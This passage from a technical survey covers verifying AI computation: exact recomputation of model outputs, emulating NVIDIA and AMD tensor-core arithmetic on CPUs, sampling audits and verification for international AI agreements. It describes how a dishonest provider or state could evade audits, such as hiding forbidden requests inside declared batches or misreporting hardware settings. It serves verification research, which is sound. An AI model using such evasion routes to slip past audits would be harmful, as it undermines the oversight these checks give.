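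In 1,000 honest runs per model, the limits never triggered a dispute. This is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%. A rate that high could cause thousands of unjustified disputes at a large service if somebody rechecked every answer. A new GPU or software version may also produce differences outside the measured range, so each one requires new measurements.

In long answers, two honest machines may also diverge where the top tokens are nearly tied. The developers suggest fixing a rule in advance for choosing between such tokens. This helps, but one machine may still compute a gap just small enough for the rule to apply while the other computes one just too large.

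### Identical machines and exact equality

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and requires everyone to use the same system. The results come from employees of Eigen Labs, which sells the service.

Each request specifies the GPU type, the driver and software versions, the random seed and the rules for choosing tokens. The software uses kernels with a fixed summation order and no atomic additions. The provider publishes the encrypted request and answer, with a signed receipt containing their hashes. Anyone may ask for an informal recheck, which carries no penalty, or file a formal challenge. In a formal challenge, committee members rerun the whole request inside TEEs and compare the bytes. They do not search for a disputed operation, since a single answer takes little compute to repeat in full.

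In 10,000 runs on two H100 machines, with 1,000 different prompts, every result matched. Changing the number of GPUs or varying the batch size by 20% made no difference. Batch sizes vary more than that in a busy service, although the kernels should in principle handle this too. Inference was 1.8% slower with the fixed kernels than with NVIDIA's library.

None of the results matched between an A100 and an H100. The hash covered the logits as well as the tokens, so a difference of about 10⁻⁷ in the logits was enough to change it, even if the text stayed the same. Under a rule of exact equality, an honest provider who used the wrong GPU would look the same as one who ran another model.

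Hardware faults also count as fraud under this rule. During testing, Alves and colleagues traced some mismatches to faulty memory and now require error-correcting memory.

The paper correctly states that a single honest replica is enough to detect fraud, but at least two thirds of the committee must agree on the verdict, and members vote in proportion to the deposits behind them. The committee also has to trust the makers of the TEEs, and some calculations still go through NVIDIA's closed-source library.

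### Matching the design to the audit

| Design | Who must share hardware | What someone must store | What may escape detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Nobody | The weights every k steps | Invented checkpoints within the tolerance |
| Rounding logs | Nobody, if the GPUs differ by less than the method allows | A log of every step, plus hashes | A choice of rounding direction near midpoints |
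| Verde with RepOps | Nobody, if the GPUs follow the float32 standard | Checkpoints and hashes | An error shared by all the companies hired |
| TAO | Nobody, after measurements on each type of GPU | Hashes and a table of limits | Changes within the limits, including some near-ties |
| EigenAI | The provider and the committee | Encrypted requests and answers | A false answer that most of the committee supports |

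Exact equality is worth some effort in a training run, because a tiny difference at one step affects every later step. The easiest way to get it is for the auditor to rent the same type of GPU as the trainer. Srivastava and colleagues repeatedly got identical results on a single type of GPU without any log. Rounding logs are useful when the auditor can't get the same type of GPU and the model is small enough for terabytes of logs to be acceptable. RepOps avoids storing logs but slows down every run, including the great majority that nobody challenges. Auditors without the right GPU may eventually be able to use an ordinary processor, since Badash and colleagues can already reproduce some GPU arithmetic on one.

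TAO is a better fit for a marketplace where many providers run the same public model on whatever GPUs they own. Its error limits should catch a smaller model or undeclared 4-bit weights. When an answer triggers a payment or settles a bet, both sides need a clear verdict on that one answer, and they can get it by using a fixed system and requiring outputs to match exactly. The provider then can't mix hardware, which is probably acceptable for such a specialised service.

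None of these designs protects a result that nobody rechecks. If auditors rerun 1% of answers at random, a single false answer has a 99% chance of being accepted, unless the customer who received it files a challenge. Whoever reruns the model also needs its weights, so a company that keeps them secret has to find an auditor it trusts or allow the check to run inside a TEE.

The search reduces the referee's work, but the auditor still has to repeat the entire training run before there is anything to search. Few auditors could afford to do that for a model that took months to train on thousands of GPUs. They could instead use spot checks, as in proof-of-learning, and repeat only some stretches between checkpoints, but require an exact match instead of allowing a tolerance. If the trainer had falsified one of 100 stretches, checking ten at random would find it 10% of the time. Srivastava and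 colleagues, like Arun and colleagues, leave training on many GPUs at once to future work, because the GPUs constantly add up each other's results and would have to do that in a fixed order too.

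## Recomputing a model's output bit for bit

A spot check that demands an exact match is fair only if an honest provider can always pass it. EigenAI ensures this by requiring everyone to use the same GPUs and special kernels. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in June 2026 that ordinary software is usually repeatable already. When two honest runs of a language model differ, the cause is usually unrecorded differences in their settings. An auditor with a full record of the settings can reproduce the output exactly, and may not need a GPU.

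### Repeated runs of unmodified software

Cankaya rented NVIDIA GPUs from two cloud companies and ran vLLM and Transformers without any of the options that force repeatable results. The prompts were typically 10,000 tokens long. Each test measured the distance between two runs' log probabilities of tokens, or between some of the model's internal values in the two runs. For generated text, both runs continued from the same tokens, so one early difference couldn't change everything after it.

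Repeated runs matched exactly whenever the GPU type, software, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs stayed the same. In one test, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights ran ten times on each of seven NVIDIA products, and each product always gave the same result at a given batch size.

The exceptions all involved weights stored as integers, which a kernel has to convert back to floating point. Qwen3-8B gave repeatable results in the 4-bit format AWQ. Its results in GPTQ, another 4-bit format, were also repeatable as long as vLLM used its Marlin kernel. With Marlin turned off, vLLM fell back on the ExLlama kernel, which combines partial sums by atomic addition, and the results varied from run to run. So an auditor can't tell from the format alone whether a run is repeatable.

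Changing the GPU usually changed the bits. Two versions of the A100 matched each other, and so did two versions of the H100 and the newer H200, but every other pair of products differed. The A100 and the A40 differed even though both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation, so Cankaya's statement that all the differences cross a boundary between chip architectures is not quite right if an architecture means a generation. The A100 and L40S also differed, although Khattak and Mikaitis found that their tensor cores treat 16-bit numbers identically. In these cases the library probably chose different kernels for the two chips.

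The results were the same whether a model's layers all ran on one GPU or were split into consecutive stretches across two or four, because the GPUs pass only finished values to one another. Splitting individual matrix products among GPUs can change the results, because it can change where the sums are divided.

An auditor with the wrong type of GPU can still detect some false claims. Cankaya divided the difference caused by a misreported setting by the difference caused by the change of GPU alone. A ratio near 1 means the auditor can't distinguish the false claim from an honest one.

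| Misreported setting | Ratio when reading a prompt | Ratio when generating text |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit format (AWQ or GPTQ) | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention software | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Marlin kernel on or off | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Number of GPUs sharing each matrix product | 0.90 | not tested |

Even on the right GPU, the batch size used during generation is hard to check by processing the finished answer in a single pass, as the statistical checks do. That method gave a ratio of 0.98 for batch size. To check it, an auditor has to repeat the generation step by step.

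### Five things to record

For an exact match, Cankaya concludes that the auditor needs a record of:

1. the type of GPU;
2. the exact weights, in the number format in which they ran;
3. how the provider divided the work among GPUs, both for reading prompts and for generating text;
4. the software versions and any custom kernels;
5. the batch size at every forward pass.

The first four items rarely change while a service is running. If the server reads some prompts and continues answers to others in the same pass, the record must also include each request's stage and length. The list covers only the arithmetic, so the auditor also needs the input, the random seed and the rules for choosing tokens.

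The fourth item has to be quite detailed. According to Khattak and Mikaitis, software can multiply 8-bit numbers on an H100 with either of two instructions. One keeps 13 bits after the binary point, while the other first converts the inputs to 16 bits and keeps 25. The driver may matter too. Yang and colleagues point out that some programs come without finished machine code for a given chip. The driver then produces the code when the program loads, so a driver update can change the output bits.

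The provider can store a hash of the last layer's values for the last token instead of saving all the internal values. These last-layer values depend on nearly everything the model computed before. The auditor recomputes them and compares hashes.

### How test inputs reveal a chip's arithmetic

The simplest way to recompute a model's output is to use the same type of GPU. An auditor without one has to imitate its arithmetic, but NVIDIA doesn't publish exactly how its tensor cores round. Hawkeye, a system by Badash and colleagues, recovers the rounding rules by multiplying small matrices chosen so that different rounding designs would give different results.

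Hawkeye first finds the order of the additions. In its tests, the tensor cores add 16 products to a running total, which makes 17 numbers. Hawkeye picks a group of these numbers and sets them to about plus or minus a million so that they cancel. It sets the others to about a millionth. If the chip adds up exactly that group first, the large numbers cancel before any small number is added, and the result is the same as if the group had been zero. If the chip adds a small number alongside the large ones, the small number is lost and the result changes.

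Hawkeye tests every possible group of the 17 numbers being added, which are a running total and 16 products. On Ampere chips, the only group of more than one number that passed was the running total with the first eight products. The chip therefore adds those nine numbers, rounds, and then adds the other eight products. Hopper chips, such as the H100, add all 17 numbers at once.

Hawkeye next measures precision by adding 1, −1 and a small number 2⁻ᶜ, increasing c until the sum is 0. On Ampere, the smallest number that gave a nonzero sum was 2⁻²⁴, and Hopper keeps one more bit. Hawkeye then replaces the small number with three quarters of 2⁻²⁴. Rounding to the nearest value would give 2⁻²⁴, but the chip returned 0, so it cuts off the bits that don't fit. Similar tests showed that it also cuts off the extra bits of the final sum.

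Under these rules, multiplying the row (65504, 1, −65504, 1) by the column (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) should give different results on Ampere and Hopper chips. The largest product lies between 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶, so an Ampere chip keeps nothing smaller than 2¹⁵⁻²⁴ = 2⁻⁹, or about 0.00195. Both small products are about 0.001, so the chip drops them and returns 0. A Hopper chip keeps multiples of 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00098, so it keeps that much of each small product and returns about 0.00195.

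Badash and colleagues found that the L40S follows the same rules as Ampere chips. The 0 they report for the L40S fits those rules, but the 0.0020 they report for an A100 doesn't, so the example isn't good evidence that the two chips' tensor cores differ.

In tests across several chip generations and number formats, Hawkeye reproduced every bit of 100,000 products of random 16 × 16 matrices. Hawkeye took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro processor. Badash and colleagues' claim that the auditor only needs to know which GPU the provider used is true of a single tensor-core instruction. To reproduce a language model's output, the auditor also needs to know how the library combines many such instructions, and has to reproduce attention and other operations that Hawkeye doesn't cover.

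Random tests can also miss rare cases. Khattak and Mikaitis compared their models of the tensor cores with real chips on millions of random inputs, but they learned about one special rule for extremely small products only after a user reported a mismatch.

### From one matrix product to a language model

Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs entirely on a CPU and follows a language model's calculation from beginning to end. Its tensor-core arithmetic comes from earlier work, including that of Khattak and Mikaitis. The emulator aligns the products and cuts off their extra bits as a tensor core does, then adds them as integers and shortens the result to float32.

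The chip includes the running total in this alignment, so it cuts more bits off the next products when the total is large than when it is near zero. The emulator therefore has to process the products in the same order as the kernel and start from the same running total.

A model also computes exponentials, reciprocals and square roots. NVIDIA's GPUs have fast circuits for these functions, but the results can be off by up to two units in the last place. Cankaya measured the circuits' outputs and saved them in tables. The table for powers of 2 covers every 32-bit input and takes up 4 GB, or about one byte per input, so it presumably stores small corrections rather than complete results.

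Compilers can also change the result by merging a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. With three significant digits, for example, 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 gives 0 if the product is rounded before the subtraction, but 0.0029 with the merged instruction. NVIDIA's compiler merges operations this way in the attention software that Cankaya emulated. In the normalisation step, it also replaces a division with multiplication by a reciprocal, and the order of additions depends on the PyTorch version. The emulator copies all of this, and rounds to bfloat16 wherever the GPU writes its results to memory in that format.

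Finally, the emulator has to account for which kernel cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source library, picks for given matrix dimensions. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in these choices, but a cuBLAS function reports them, so the emulator can look them up in a catalogue. Building the catalogue for a particular model takes minutes on each type of GPU. Each kernel in it uses one of four summation patterns.

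### What the emulator reproduced

The tests used Qwen3-4B, a small model with 36 blocks. Each block has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Cankaya first compared the emulator with CUTLASS, a kernel library for NVIDIA GPUs.

- In the feed-forward part, no bfloat16 value differed on the A100, L40, L40S or H100, with texts of up to 8,000 tokens.
- In the attention part, all 71 million values matched on an A100 with a text of 4,000 tokens.
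- A complete run through all 36 blocks matched on an A100, with texts of 32 and 250 tokens.

Standard PyTorch uses cuBLAS rather than CUTLASS, so the comparison with cuBLAS is closer to what an auditor would face. The emulator matched cuBLAS on the A100 and L40S at every length tested from 100 to 4,000 tokens. On the H100 it matched from 250 tokens upwards, but at 100 tokens 37.9% of the values from one matrix product differed, because cuBLAS had switched to a proprietary kernel whose summation order the emulator didn't have. In a separate comparison on the L40, CUTLASS and cuBLAS gave different results. With a 256-token text, as many as 71% of the values from one product differed, mostly by one or two units in the last place.

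This is strong evidence that an ordinary processor can reproduce a language model's output exactly. The result falls short of a general emulator for NVIDIA GPUs, because only one small model ran from start to finish, on one type of GPU and with short texts.

### How many records an auditor has to check

An auditor can't recompute everything a large provider does, but a random sample may be enough. Suppose the provider has misreported a share p of its records. A record picked at random is correct with probability 1 − p, and k independent picks are all correct with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

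1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If the provider misreports p = 0.1% of its records and the auditor checks k = 3,200 of them, the chance that every checked record is correct is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%, so the auditor catches the provider about 96% of the time. With 32,000 checks, the auditor has the same chance of catching a provider that misreports 0.01%. The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so a large company needs no more checks than a small one. The provider must commit to its records before it learns which ones the auditor will check.

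The formula also assumes that the picks are independent. In Cankaya's example, the 3,200 requests come from 50 batches of 64. If a provider misreports a batch's size, every record in that batch is false, so false records come in clusters. If 0.1% of batches are false, checking 50 batches has only a 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, chance of finding at least one.

The auditor can avoid this by picking 3,200 requests from 3,200 different batches. That shouldn't increase the computation needed for emulation, because a request's result depends on how many other requests are in its batch, not on their content. The emulator could calculate one request alone, using the kernel for the reported batch size. An auditor using a real GPU would have to fill the other 63 places in a batch of 64 with dummy text, which could take up to 64 times as much computation.

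Emulation may still be very slow. For 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, a model that uses 100 billion weights per token needs about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Cankaya estimates that three large server processors could do this in a day at their normal speed, and multiplies by at least ten to allow for emulation, which gives at least 30 processors. Hawkeye's timings suggest a far larger allowance. It ran at about 2.7 billion operations a second on an M4 Pro, so the same audit would keep about 16,000 of those processors busy for a day. Hawkeye's code is an unoptimised baseline, and the server processors are much bigger, but each of the 30 would still have to run about 500 times as fast as Hawkeye did. For now, an auditor who needs thousands of checks a day should probably get the right GPUs.

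### Checking an international agreement

Cankaya's intended use was an agreement between rival states to restrain AI development. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers, including Cankaya's, explains that an approximate match would leave room for a cheater to hide information in the outputs. The expected cheater is a government that has signed the agreement and will break it only if it is unlikely to get caught.

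Such a government might slip forbidden requests into the batches of a declared service. Suppose the record lists four requests in a batch, but the server processed six. If the library adds numbers in a different order for six requests than for four, the four declared answers will differ slightly from the ones the auditor calculates, and the check will fail.

Batch-invariant kernels would hide this trick, because the four answers would be the same either way. Cankaya therefore suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose results depend on batch size. But even with ordinary kernels, the check can expose some hidden requests but can't reliably count them, because neighbouring batch sizes sometimes give identical results and batch size stops affecting the results when the model reads a long prompt.

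The auditor also needs to know that the provider hasn't left whole batches out of its records. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices on every data cable between a computing cluster and the outside world, which hash all the traffic. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how recomputation would fit in:

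1. The devices send the hashes to both sides, while the data itself stays in the data centre.
2. The operator keeps the data, along with a record of what the servers were doing and with which settings.
3. The auditor later picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator passes the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside the data centre. There are at least three, one trusted by each side and one by a third party.
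5. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, reruns the declared computation and compares the results.
6. If all the computers agree, they release a very short verdict.

The hardware that reruns the model doesn't receive the operator's claimed output, so it can't copy that output. The weights and the customers' data never leave the building.

A mismatch still wouldn't prove that anybody cheated. The record may be wrong, or a stray particle may have flipped a bit in memory. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if its members treated every fault as a violation, but that cheaters could blame technical faults if members always accepted that excuse. Members would have to find out in advance how often systems fail when nobody cheats, and agree on how to investigate. The system is a working draft, and Cankaya invites experts to point out its flaws.

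### Larger models, closed kernels and training

Most leading models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. The emulator doesn't handle them. In repeated runs with contexts of about 120,000 tokens, several of these models gave identical results, but Kimi-K2-Thinking did not, because of the way it unpacks its 4-bit weights. Cankaya inspected the code of a Qwen mixture-of-experts model and found no operation that the emulator lacks. Extending the emulator to these models therefore looks feasible, though vLLM merges some of the operations into a single kernel that the emulator would have to reproduce exactly.

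Closed kernels are less of an obstacle than they were in June. Yang and colleagues rebuilt the arithmetic of cuBLAS for the H100 and two newer GPUs. On the GB300, one of the newer chips, their version matched the library bit for bit on 110,753 of 110,813 random matrix sizes in a 16-bit format. They traced the other 60 to a bug in cuBLAS, which leaves out the end of some very long sums. In one case, when given 8,648 ones to add, the library returns 8,640 because it divides the sum among nine groups of threads that each add exactly 960 terms, leaving out the last eight.

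PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication doesn't use the faulty routine, so the bug should rarely affect an audit. But an auditor's program would have to reproduce any such bug, because if it computed the correct sum, an honest provider's output wouldn't match and the provider would look dishonest. The bug also affects different matrix sizes in different versions of the library, so auditors would need to check an emulator after each update. For attention, Yang and colleagues offer only a theoretical description.

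They also wrote a tool that could make updates easier to handle. It analyses two compiled kernels to determine whether they must return the same bits. In tests on 51,152 compiled versions of various kernels, it never labelled two as equal when their outputs differed. It sometimes failed to identify kernels that do return the same bits, which would mean extra work for an auditor but wouldn't hide a change.

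Exact recomputation is further off for training, because Cankaya tested only inference. Some backward-pass kernels, including parts of the widely used attention program FlashAttention-3, use atomic addition. Developers can replace these kernels with repeatable versions, as DeepSeek did, but if a company hasn't done so, no record it gives an auditor would make an exact match possible.

### Other chips, and what the records leave out

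For AMD's chips, researchers have so far modelled only the matrix circuits. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) covers three generations, from the MI100 to the MI300X. By the paper's description, the MI100 adds four 16-bit products exactly before it rounds, so it should return about 0.0020008 for the row and column with 65,504. The MI300X has the same 24 bits as an A100 and should return 0.

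The final model of AMD's MI300 series chips matched the hardware on 10 million random inputs in each 16-bit format. An earlier version had passed a million tests before a slightly longer run exposed a mismatch. To emulate a whole language model running on these chips, somebody would still have to work out AMD's kernels and approximate functions.

Providers could avoid most of this work by running models in whole-number arithmetic, where the order of additions doesn't matter as long as no total overflows. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical logits from a language model on two very different types of processor, ARM and x86-64. When an image model converted this way marked an object in a test image, all 65,536 pixels of its result matched the floating-point version's, although its raw scores differed by up to 0.049. However, providers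 would have to serve the integer version to their customers, and an auditor can't use this method to check answers a floating-point model has already given.

Exact recomputation also requires the exact weights. A company that keeps its weights secret would have to host the auditor's computers in its own building or use a trusted execution environment. A matching output confirms an entry in the provider's records only if a false entry would have changed the bits. For example, a provider could claim to have spread a model's layers over four GPUs when it had used two, and every hash would still match.
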